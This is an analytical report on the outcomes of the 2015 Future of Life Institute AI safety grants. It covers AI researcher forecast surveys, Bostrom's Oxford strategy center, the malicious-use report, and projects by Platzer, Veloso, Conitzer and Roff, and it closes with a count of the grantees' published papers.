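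The survey took place during the grant period, but the grant was only one source of support. In the acknowledgments, Grace and her co-authors thank the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, without giving amounts or grant numbers. They also credit Bostrom with inspiring the work. Grace belonged to both the Oxford institute and AI Impacts, and her co-author Evans had a separate grant from the Future of Life Institute.

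### How wording changed the dates

Some respondents answered a different question, about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The average probability they gave reached 50 percent after about 120 years, some 75 years later than the answer for all tasks. The two answers should be close, since occupations consist of tasks.

Some respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability, while others gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the second produces later dates. When the team repeated the survey in 2023, respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years when asked the first way and within 34 years when asked the second.

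Other answers contradicted one another more directly. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better than people within 45 years. Those tasks include AI research, yet respondents gave even odds of automating the job of AI researcher only after 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied.

Grace and colleagues had no evidence about which form of question was more accurate, so they averaged the two. They reported the dates for tasks and occupations separately, but 2061, the date for tasks, became better known. If the emphasis had been on occupations, the researchers surveyed would have seemed to expect human-level AI in the 2130s.

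### The repeat surveys

A different team surveyed 296 researchers in 2019. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), first-time respondents gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016. The team also resurveyed some of the original respondents, whose combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076.

Grace's team repeated its survey in 2022 and 2023. The dates in the table come from the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

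| Survey | Respondents | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for all tasks moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and then by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were little more than a year apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those last two surveys. The 2023 survey also covered six conferences and journals instead of two, but respondents from the four new ones held similar opinions, so the larger sample does not explain the change.

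Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 32 tasks came forward by an average of one year. Grace and colleagues found that 15 of 18 tasks had later dates than in 2016. The method may explain part of this. The team kept every task from 2016, including any that AI could already do. The curves it fitted also start at the time of the survey, so a forecast could never fall in the past.

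Opinions about safety research changed more steadily. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it a higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. The 2015 grants may have contributed a little to the increase, but AI had changed so much that nobody could isolate their effect.

The 2023 survey is the latest with published results. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results of a 2024 survey as "coming soon".

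### The 2016 forecasts and what happened

Enough time has passed to check some of the answers from 2016. Each row's forecast is the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

| Task | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Robots could fold clothes by 2024, but more slowly than people |
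| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | GPT-4 earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on a past Putnam exam in 2025; the best human entrant had scored 90 |
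| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 |

The researchers made their largest mistakes in mathematics. They were nearly right about poker, somewhat too cautious about programs and essays, and too optimistic about laundry, which requires a robot to handle soft objects quickly.

Respondents to the 2023 survey made a similar mistake. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024 preprint) reports that they expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 22 years and to solve a long-standing problem in 27, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Less than three years after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that about 10,000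 AI agents had found it in 88 hours.

The 2016 task also required the machine to choose which theorems to prove, whereas people chose this problem. Even so, a forecast of 2059 was far too late for the difficult part. Gaps of more than 20 years on related tasks suggest that the respondents misunderstood which abilities would be hard for machines, though one early event would not prove a forecast wrong, since half of all such events should happen before their 50 percent dates. The samples were also small, with 31 people answering the question about theorems in 2016 and 45 the one about the Putnam competition.

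More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. AI experts did better than both the general public and superforecasters (the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events), but they still expected slower progress than occurred.

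### Criticisms and replies

Critics have focused on who answered the surveys. People who worry about AI may be more willing to spend 15 minutes answering questions about it, which would make the profession look more worried than it is.

In 2017 Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of researchers who had not responded. The respondents had fewer citations on average (2,741 compared with 4,528) and less time in the field (8.6 years compared with 11.1). These differences are not trivial, but neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence.

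Grace answered the criticism more fully in the AI Impacts post. The 2023 invitation went to about 20,000 researchers and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 15 percent took part, and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit out of annoyance at the extinction questions. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5 percent, the same as for the whole group.

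That last comparison is the best reply, because people who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to join a survey to promote their views on it. It also reveals a different weakness, since their estimates are not worth much as forecasts.

Grace conceded the other main criticism, that the answers are inconsistent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 survey "Full of Contradictions", and Grace listed "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions first among its limitations. Respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be far wrong. Estimates of small probabilities are a particular problem. In another study, a group estimated the probability of extinction as almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replied that only one study had found such an effect, and that a person who meant a tiny number would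 more naturally answer 0 or 1 percent than 5.

Grace defended the surveys mainly as a record of opinion. Many people had assumed that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys disproved that. This defense fits the evidence better than any claim that researchers can predict dates. The first survey was the 16th most discussed research paper of 2017, and Pillay (2024), in a TIME profile of Grace, credited the surveys with giving the public some sense of what AI researchers expect.

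### The Oxford-Cambridge center

The larger award was for the Oxford-Cambridge strategy center. Bostrom proposed to develop policies that governments and companies could use to reduce the long-term risks of AI. He argued that policy had often come only after a dangerous technology was in use, as with nuclear fission, and that safety strategies for AI might take decades to put into practice. He attributed the danger to "bad actors", such as irresponsible governments, and to the unprecedented power of the technology itself.

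The new body was called the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. It hired Miles Brundage as a policy research fellow, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*. He built a mathematical model of openness in AI development and met officials at the European Commission. The institute also held a four-day workshop with CSER, its partner in Cambridge, on policies for responsible AI development.

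The center's output is hard to separate from the rest of the Oxford institute's work. The institute had about 24 people in 2016, including associates and support staff, and raised £1.4 million in new pledges that year. It reported three academic papers on openness, policy and strategy but did not say which funds paid for them. One was a working paper by Bostrom, Carrick Flynn and the political scientist Allan Dafoe on how to coordinate and govern the development of superintelligent machines. The institute also listed Grace's survey as an AI strategy achievement, so the survey appears in the records of both grant recipients.

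### Bostrom's argument about openness

Bostrom finished "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" in April 2016, four months after the founding of OpenAI, which had promised to share its research widely. The journal Global Policy published it in 2017. Bostrom separately considered a developer's openness about its code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, systems' capabilities, and goals.

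Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, because copying software costs almost nothing and more people can use it if it is free. The long-term effects are less clear, since openness also helps the leader's competitors catch up.

Bostrom worried that sharing code and research could produce a race in which a developer could win only by skipping any safety measure that caused a delay. For example, a laboratory 12 months ahead of its nearest rival could spend six months making its system safe and still finish first. If it published its code and the rival narrowed the gap to two months, the laboratory would lose its lead by doing the same work, so it might skip it. This objection does not apply to sharing safety techniques or being open about goals, and Bostrom favored both.

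Bostrom also discussed good long-term reasons for openness. A large lead could give one company or government enormous power, whereas openness spreads that power more widely. Outsiders can contribute to safety more easily if they can study the most advanced systems. Openness may also bring advanced AI sooner, which would let more people alive today benefit from it. Bostrom thought speed mattered much less to someone who gives equal weight to future generations, because a short delay matters little to those generations compared with a lower risk of catastrophe.

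The case for secrecy depends on how the leader would use its extra time. If the laboratory in the example spent all 12 months making its system more powerful, its lead would not improve safety. Bostrom's paper clearly set out what each side in later debates about publishing AI models has to show, but it did not settle whether real companies would use any of their lead for safety.

### The malicious use report

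In February 2017 the center held a workshop in Oxford on bad actors and AI, which Brundage helped organize. The Future of Humanity Institute listed participants from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A year later, the workshop led to a report, "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", whose 26 authors included Evans, Steinhardt and Amodei. Brundage and Shahar Avin of CSER were the lead authors.

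"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. For example, a criminal writing convincing, personalized scam emails has to research each victim, which limits the number of victims. A program that does the research and writing removes that limit. The report also warned about drone attacks and fake political videos.

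They recommended that AI researchers borrow practices from computer security, where people who find a flaw often report it privately before publishing it. They also suggested assessing the risks of some AI research before deciding how much to publish. These recommendations addressed the question in Bostrom's paper in practical terms, but were concerned with criminals and hostile governments instead of competing laboratories.

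The report is the clearest result of the $1.5 million award. It dealt with one of the two dangers in the original proposal, it came from a workshop the center held, and Brundage, a fellow at the center, led it. He moved to OpenAI in 2018 and worked on policy there until 2024.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI

In 2016 Dafoe and Flynn also set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers by the end of the year. In 2018 this work became the Governance of AI Program at the Future of Humanity Institute, with Dafoe as director. The program left Oxford University in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, and trains people for careers in the subject.

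The Future of Life Institute's award supported the environment in which GovAI began, but it was not GovAI's founding grant. The institute's review described Dafoe and Flynn's group alongside the center without calling it part of the center. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger sum for the Oxford institute, up to about £13.4 million over three years.

GovAI is also connected to the survey through Dafoe, who co-authored it. GovAI's website lists *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* along with its coverage by the BBC, The Economist and others, although GovAI did not exist when the paper came out.

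### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. In its closing statement, it blamed growing administrative difficulties with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. According to the statement, the faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. This is only the institute's side of the dispute, but it suggests that a lack of donors did not cause the closure, since the institute could not accept new money.

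GovAI had left three years earlier and survived. CSER, the partner at Cambridge, continued its work. Bostrom left Oxford and founded a small organization, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Many former staff had already moved to AI companies or new research groups, such as Evans's Truthful AI. The center that the Future of Life Institute had funded did not last as a separate institution, so its legacy is its publications, its researchers' careers and GovAI.

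### Which award left more per dollar

AI Impacts probably produced more lasting work per dollar than the strategy center. With its $49,310 grant, it helped produce a survey that people still cite and became the first in a series, and it also researched hardware and technological jumps. The center produced more lasting work in total, but it cost 30 times as much, and the Future of Humanity Institute would probably have written some of the same papers without it.

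The comparison depends heavily on how much credit each grant deserves. Suppose the AI Impacts grant was responsible for one-fifth of the survey, with the rest due to other funders and the co-authors' Oxford and Yale salaries. The center would then have to be worth about six such surveys to match the AI Impacts grant per dollar (30 ÷ 5). Someone who credits the center with the malicious use report alone would probably say it was worth less than that, while someone who thinks GovAI would not exist without the center could easily say it was worth at least that much.

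The later surveys complicate the calculation further, because much of the 2016 survey's value now comes from comparing it with them, and other funders paid for them. Grace put the payments to respondents in a recent survey at about $100,000, twice the entire 2015 grant.

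## Grants to established research programs: verification, explanation, machine ethics and weapons

The Oxford-Cambridge center was a new organization, but many other awards went to researchers who already had a program, students and other funders. The grants may have changed what these researchers studied or only paid for work already under way. Four awards, worth $736,918 together (11 percent of the total), show how much the effect varied. André Platzer and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University and Vincent Conitzer of Duke University each received $200,000. Heather Roff, who worked at Arizona State University and Oxford, received $136,918.

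### A worry about relabeled research

About a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had become more concerned about proposals that "nominally address" AI safety. It feared that some researchers were continuing work they would have done anyway instead of looking for open problems in controlling AI or making it reliable. It did not name most projects, to avoid damaging reputations, so outsiders cannot tell whether it meant any of these four.

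Open Philanthropy also had reason to fund such researchers because it believed the competition had prompted people in neighboring fields to consider what they could do about safety, and had made the subject seem more legitimate. On this view, a project that changed little at first could still be worth the money if a respected professor came to take safety seriously and passed the interest on to students.

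This reply is hard to disprove because it could justify almost any grant to a well-known professor. One test is whether the researchers kept working on safety after the grant. If safety was only a label, they should have dropped it when the funding ended. Their earlier work matters too, since someone who was already interested would probably have continued without a grant.

### Platzer: proving that a car can always stop

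Platzer studies systems in which a computer controls something that moves, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot. His software, KeYmaera, helps engineers prove that such a system stays safe. His method covers a controller that keeps making decisions while the car moves, whereas the stopping-distance calculation for the priorities document covered only a single decision to brake.

Suppose a car traveling at speed v is a distance d from a parked truck. Its brakes slow it at rate b, its engine can speed it up at rate a, and its computer makes a new decision every t seconds. The car can still stop in time if

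d ≥ v²/(2b)

The proof uses this condition as an invariant, which means a statement that stays true whatever the controller does. It has three steps:

1. Assume the condition holds at the start.
2. Show that braking preserves it. While the car brakes, d shrinks at rate v. The stopping distance v²/(2b) also shrinks at rate v, because its rate of change is 2v × b/(2b). The difference between the two therefore stays the same.
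3. Allow the car to accelerate only if it could still stop after doing so for t seconds:

d ≥ vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b)

If every decision preserves the condition, it remains true after any number of decisions, and the car never hits the truck. With v = 20 meters per second, b = 8, a = 2 and t = 0.5, the car needs 10.25 meters for the half-second of acceleration and about 27.6 meters to brake afterwards. It may therefore accelerate when the truck is 40 meters away, but not when it is 37 meters away. The proof covers every speed and distance, including those left out of a simulation that checks thousands of them.

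Real systems require much longer proofs. Platzer's team had already used KeYmaera to analyze ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid midair collisions, but the work took considerable effort. The grant was meant to speed up such proofs, especially for systems that use AI.

Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (2016) describes the first year's results. The grant supported the first public release of the source code of KeYmaera X, the newer version of the software. Platzer's group added ways to replace one part of a long formula with an equivalent part without taking the formula apart, like replacing 2 + 2 with 4 inside a long sum. They tried some of these tools on parts of the existing ACAS X proof. Platzer and Nathan Fulton, a student, also developed a way to write a proof as a certificate that a separate program could check. Platzer taught an undergraduate course with the software,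 which the team improved after watching students use it.

The work was useful, but almost none of it was specific to AI. The team planned to build models of AI controllers in the second year.

Fulton and Platzer extended the method to learning systems in "Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods" (2018). A learning controller changes its behavior as it trains, so engineers cannot prove in advance exactly what it will do. But the proof for the braking car requires only that there is enough room to brake when the controller accelerates, regardless of why it accelerates. A learning controller can therefore try any action that passes this test, and the proof still applies.

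A monitor also checks whether the world behaves as the model assumes. If the car reaches ice, for example, the guarantee no longer holds, so the system stops trying to drive efficiently and tries to return to conditions the model covers. Fulton and Platzer tested the approach on a simple model of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead.

The approach works only where someone can write down the relevant physics and define a collision, and nobody has a comparable equation for a chatbot giving medical advice.

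Platzer had plenty of other funding. *Research Projects of André Platzer* lists a selection of 14 projects, with funders including the National Science Foundation, the US Navy and the Department of Transportation. One of the foundation's projects was about how such systems reason about knowledge and learning. Another project, which Veloso also helped lead, was part of HACMS, the DARPA program that the priorities document had cited. Without the grant, government agencies would probably have paid for much of the first-year work.

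Open Philanthropy's worry therefore fits the first year well, but the later work less so. Platzer later led a general project on finding invariants automatically, which continued the original program, but also kept working on AI. In 2024 Platzer and two co-authors published a method for proving that neural-network controllers are safe. The Future of Life Institute's grant may have encouraged this research, although the growing use of neural networks in cars and aircraft would have been reason enough to pursue it.

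### Veloso: robots that describe their routes

Veloso's CoBots are mobile robots that carry objects and guide visitors around a Carnegie Mellon building. By 2016 they had traveled more than 1,000 kilometers, often out of the researchers' sight. According to *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions* (Marquart, 2016), the team began to wonder what had happened on those trips and why the robots had chosen their routes. The robots worked entirely with numbers, such as distances to walls and motor speeds, which meant little to a visitor.

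The team wrote a program that turns a recorded route into sentences. It divides the route into segments, then chooses a phrase for each one. The wording depends on three settings, which make up what Veloso called the "verbalization space". They determine how technical the language is, which part of the route the program covers, and whether it describes every segment or summarizes.

For example, suppose a robot drives 25 meters from an elevator, turns right and drives 15 meters down a corridor to an office.

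| Listener | Settings | Description |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor | Everyday language, whole route, summary | "I went from the elevator to the office in 50 seconds." |
| A developer | Measurements, whole route, every segment | "I drove 25 meters in 30 seconds, turned right 90 degrees, and drove 15 meters in 20 seconds. My battery fell from 81 to 80 percent." |
| Someone checking the corridor | Measurements, corridor only, summary | "I drove 15 meters along the corridor in 20 seconds." |

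A person who asks for more detail changes the settings, and the robot describes the same trip again.

The group published two papers on this in the summer of 2016, and Kumar (2016) summarized both in *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso*. In one, the group demonstrated the program on a CoBot moving around the university's buildings. For the other, they studied how people ask for different kinds of description in conversation. They used the results to train a language model that converts a request into settings, then demonstrated it in a dialogue system where people could ask about a trip and adjust the level of detail.

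These tests measured whether a robot could give people the kind of description they asked for. For safety, it matters more whether the descriptions help people notice mistakes they would otherwise miss. It is also easier for a robot to report that it turned right at the elevator than to explain why it didn't go straight on. Veloso wanted robots to give such explanations too, and hoped people would eventually be able to correct them in ordinary language, for instance by telling a robot to take another route next time.

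The CoBots' descriptions are fairly trustworthy because the program builds them from a record of where the robot went. A large neural network has no comparable record of its reasons, so its fluent explanation may not match the computation that produced its answer, a problem the 2016 method does not solve.

The robots existed before the grant, but Marquart described conversation between robots and people as a new direction for the team. The grant therefore seems to have paid for new research on existing robots, which is a reasonable use of $200,000, since a new fleet would have cost far more. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the awards, Veloso welcomed the chance to work on making AI robots more transparent, and transparency was one of the subjects that Open Philanthropy found particularly promising.

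Veloso left in 2018 to lead AI research at the bank JPMorgan. Her group there studies subjects including explainability, according to IEEE Bangalore's *Manuela M Veloso*. Her interest in explanations outlasted the grant, but this is weak evidence of a commitment to AI safety. Banks have their own reasons to want explanations, since American law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down.

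### Conitzer and Sinnott-Armstrong: learning moral judgments

Conitzer, a computer scientist, worked with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and others at Duke to build moral judgment into AI. They wanted a system to consider promises, rights and intentions as well as consequences. They planned to collect people's moral judgments, use machine learning to find patterns in them, and put those patterns into a program.

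In the first year, Conitzer's team tried to predict how people would rate the wrongness of various actions on a scale from 1 to 5. *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* (Kumar, 2016) reported that their best program was right 55 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time, but that is easy to beat. If 40 percent of the ratings were 5s, for example, a program that always guessed 5 would be right 40 percent of the time.

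The team's most detailed study was *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), by Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute's grant paid for part of it, and a Templeton foundation, the National Science Foundation and Duke also contributed.

A kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor but cannot use that donor's kidney. If two patients can each use the other's donor, they can swap donors. With many patients, so many combinations are possible that exchanges use software to choose the swaps. Sometimes two choices produce the same number of transplants, as when one patient could swap with either of two others but not both. The standard software breaks the tie arbitrarily, and the Duke team wanted to break it according to people's moral views.

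They first asked 100 people recruited online which facts about a patient should and should not affect priority. Eighty said age should count, but the instructions had used age as an example. Fifty-three named health-related behavior, such as diet or drug use, and 44 named general health. Only 18 named having dependents, such as young children, so the team kept the top three factors.

They then described eight imaginary patients, one for each combination of age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (rarely or five drinks a day) and other health (otherwise healthy or skin cancer in remission). Another 289 people chose who should get a kidney in each of the 28 possible pairs. The participants chose the 30-year-old who rarely drank and was otherwise healthy in 94 percent of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4 percent. They also tended to favor light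 drinkers with cancer over otherwise healthy heavy drinkers of the same age.

The researchers converted these 8,092 choices into a score p for each type of patient, using the formula that Christiano's team applied to video clips, with p in place of eʳ. The chance that people prefer patient i to patient j is

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The most popular patient had a score of 1, and an otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission had a score of 0.236. The formula predicts that people will prefer the first patient about 81 percent of the time (1/1.236).

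The adapted software first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the scores. It then chooses the solution with the highest total score among those with that many transplants. It never replaces two transplants with one for a high-scoring patient, because the survey's respondents had not judged such trades.

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. The standard and adapted software both matched about 61.7 percent of patients overall. The standard version treated all eight patient types alike, while the adapted version matched the most popular type nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all the difference was among patients who were hard to match because they had blood type O or their donor had type AB.

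In a further test, they replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers between 1 and 0.993, keeping the patients in the same order. The results barely changed, which is useful because the size of the gaps between the original scores is hard to justify. A score of 0.236 does not mean that saving that patient matters about a quarter as much as saving a patient with a score of 1.

The study's results also depend heavily on whom researchers ask and what they ask about. A heavy drinker may have an illness that is hard to control, and respondents had no expert advice about what cancer in remission means for survival. Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their scores in a real exchange, which would need to consult patients, donors and doctors. In an interview that Kumar reproduced, Conitzer acknowledged that a survey from a century ago would have produced much more racist and sexist judgments,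 so a program that copies current views could preserve their mistakes.

Freedman reused the survey data in a follow-up paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), and *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) cites the original study.

Conitzer also stayed with the subject. In 2024 he published the book *Moral AI* with Sinnott-Armstrong and Jana Schaich Borg, a co-author of the kidney study. According to slides for his talk, also titled *Moral AI*, he now directs a laboratory on cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon and has a post at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. His continued work on the subject is good evidence against relabeling. The grant's effect is less certain because the team might have managed with the Templeton money alone.

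### Roff: human control of weapons

Roff's project was about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but the phrase had no settled definition. Article 36, a British organization that campaigns on weapons, had introduced the phrase before the grant and became Roff's partner in the project.

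Roff and Moyes wrote a briefing for diplomats who met in Geneva in April 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2017), a set of slides about the project, reproduces part of it. The briefing started from the claims that most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon.

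*AI Researcher Heather Roff* (Kumar, 2016) reports that the briefing's conditions for meaningful human control included predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, and enough time for a person to intervene. For example, an officer who approves a strike on a radar station, knows what else is nearby and can cancel the attack has some meaningful control. An officer who launches a weapon to search a large area for several hours has much less, even though a human decided to launch it.

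Roff also compiled a dataset of existing weapons. At earlier UN meetings, delegates had usually mentioned only two or three deployed systems that seemed autonomous, and the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for more information. Roff used public sources to describe weapons made by the largest manufacturers in the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France. Kumar reported a total of 284 systems in September 2016, but the total in the January 2017 slides was 256.

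For most abilities, Roff recorded a 1 if the weapon had it and a 0 if it did not. She then gave the abilities different weights and combined them into three scores, each with a maximum of 1. Self-mobility covers moving, navigating, homing in on a target and staying active for a long time. Self-direction covers finding, identifying and ranking targets. Self-determination covers setting goals, changing them and learning. If the weights were equal, a missile that could move, navigate and home in on a target but not stay in the air for long would score 0.75 for self-mobility.

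Most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any could set their own goals. This shifted the discussion from imaginary killer robots to existing missiles and defense systems that already had some autonomy. Roff expected newer weapons to need more self-determination, because militaries wanted to give them vaguer tasks.

Diplomats heard about the project. Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 spoke separately at a Red Cross meeting in March 2016 and at the UN meeting in April, and in December they spoke at an event Canada hosted. Roff also published a final paper for that December's treaty conference. Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* summarized its argument that if the laws of war require human commanders to make judgments such as whether an attack would harm too many civilians, those laws severely limit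 where anyone can use autonomous weapons.

The project's effect on the diplomats' positions is less clear. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, credited a series of Article 36 papers, which began before the grant, with putting human control at the center of the debate. The definition that the briefing tried to supply was still in dispute ten years later. In May 2025 delegates were discussing what kind of control to require, now under the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch (2025) told them it continued to support meaningful human control. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) called the word "meaningful" too vague and proposed "mindful" instead.

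Roff wrote about autonomous weapons before and after 2015. Roff's résumé (2018) lists further papers on trust in such weapons and on legal reviews of them, and a fellowship at a Cambridge center that studies the future of intelligence. Open Philanthropy thought it somewhat likely that at least some of the competition's six policy and strategy projects would have gone ahead without the grants, and Roff's was probably one of the six. The dataset is the part of the project that most plausibly depended on the grant, because coding hundreds of weapons takes a long time and the Red Cross had asked for the information, apparently without paying for it.

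The work also drew Roff further into AI. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, Roff described becoming fascinated by how people build AI systems and appalled at how carelessly they collected data. Open Philanthropy had hoped for this kind of change, although Roff did not attribute it to the grant.

### Which professors the grants drew in

The number of these projects that only "nominally" addressed safety depends partly on how safety is defined. All four aimed to prevent AI from causing harm, and all complied with the competition's rule against research that only makes AI more capable. But none dealt mainly with machines that might escape human control, the danger that had worried the small institutes. Conitzer told his interviewer that such machines were still a long way off, though worth thinking about in advance. His project appears to have changed his research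 more than Platzer's project changed Platzer's, even though Platzer's work on reliability was closer to what Open Philanthropy said it wanted.

It is harder to check whether established professors made the subject respectable, as hoped. Veloso, a former president of the AAAI, spoke in June 2016 at a White House workshop in Pittsburgh on the safety and control of AI, and Conitzer joined a panel on keeping AI beneficial at the AAAI's own conference. Such events probably made it easier for other researchers to take an interest. But both professors would have been natural choices as speakers even without a grant, and the White House had its own reasons for holding the workshop.

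The grants may have influenced students more than the professors who won them. $200,000 is about enough to support one doctoral student for three years, and students are usually freer to choose a new subject than professors with laboratories to run. Fulton went from improving a general proof tool to making learning systems safe. Rachel Freedman, the kidney study's lead author, later did doctoral research at Russell's center in Berkeley.

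## What the grants produced and whether they started a lasting academic field

Among the recipients of 14 grants, worth $3.84 million or 57 percent of the total, most kept working on the same or a related subject, but with funding from someone other than the Future of Life Institute.

| Recipient | Amount | Main output | What happened to the work | Next main funder or employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
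| Stuart Russell | $342,727 | Cooperative game for learning preferences | Continued at his Berkeley center | Open Philanthropy ($5.6 million) |
| Owain Evans | $227,212 | Models of biased choices | He stayed in AI safety but changed subject | Future of Humanity Institute |
| Paul Christiano | $50,000 | Part of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Continued at a company | OpenAI |
| Percy Liang | $255,160 | Estimating errors without labels | Continued, then moved to evaluating large models | Open Philanthropy ($1.3 million) |
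| Thomas Dietterich | $200,000 | Theory of anomaly detection | Continued | DARPA ($6.5 million, for a team led by Alan Fern) |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 | Logical induction, quantilizers | Continued for a few years | Open Philanthropy ($4.25 million) |
| Ramana Kumar | $36,750 | Design for an agent that relies on proofs | Unfinished in 2017 | DeepMind |
| Bas Steunebrink | $196,650 | Papers on experience-based AI | More papers in 2017 | Unclear |
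| Katja Grace, AI Impacts | $49,310 | Survey of AI researchers | Repeated in 2022 and 2023 | Other donors |
| Nick Bostrom | $1,500,000 | Report on malicious uses of AI | The center closed, but GovAI continues | Open Philanthropy (up to £13.4 million) |
| André Platzer | $200,000 | Tools for proving that machines are safe | Continued, with more work on AI | US government agencies |
| Manuela Veloso | $200,000 | Robots that describe their routes | Continued in part, at a bank | JPMorgan |
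| Vincent Conitzer | $200,000 | Kidney exchange study | Continued | Templeton foundation and others |
| Heather Roff | $136,918 | Dataset of autonomous weapons | Continued | Fellowship at Cambridge |

Open Philanthropy was the next large funder of Russell's center, Liang, MIRI and Bostrom's institute, and awarded them more than ten times what they had won in 2015. The competition may have helped Open Philanthropy see which groups used money well, but it already knew most of these people and would probably have found them anyway.

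Grant size was a poor predictor of results. Christiano's $50,000 supported work on the most influential paper connected with the program, and Grace's $49,310 helped pay for a survey that people still cite. Steunebrink received about twice their combined amount and produced little that others used.

### Counting the papers

The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* credits the grantees with 43 "published, peer-reviewed papers", but the list at the back has only 42 entries. The list on the institute's website has 43 because it includes the 2013 technical report from Steunebrink's project. The *FLI September, 2016 Newsletter* had put the number at 45.

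For the following year, the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* reports a total of 33 academic papers, then lists 43 items. The table sorts the items on the website's list and the 2017 list by where each appeared.

| Type of item | 2016 list | 2017 list |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | 25 | 21 |
| Journal articles | 2 | 4 |
| Books and book chapters | 0 | 2 |
| Workshop and symposium papers | 8 | 6 |
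| Preprints, reports and items with no venue | 8 | 2 |
| Papers still under review or in preparation | 0 | 5 |
| Repeats from the 2016 list | 0 | 2 |
| Magazine articles | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 43 | 43 |

Computer scientists publish their main results at selective conferences, which matter as much as journals do in other fields. Counted by that standard, the grantees had 27 papers on the 2016 list and 25 new ones on the 2017 list. That makes 52, compared with 76 when the institute's own totals for the two lists are added together.

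A more generous count would include books and workshop papers, since most workshops review submissions, though less strictly. That gives 35 for 2016 and 33 for 2017. By this count, the institute's 2017 total is defensible, but its 2016 total is eight too high. Some of those eight were published later. Bostrom's paper on openness, for example, was a technical report in 2016 and a journal article in 2017.

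Both lists also omit "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the survey of AI researchers, although these works acknowledge the institute's support. The omissions matter more than the eight doubtful entries, because the two works had more readers than almost anything on the lists.

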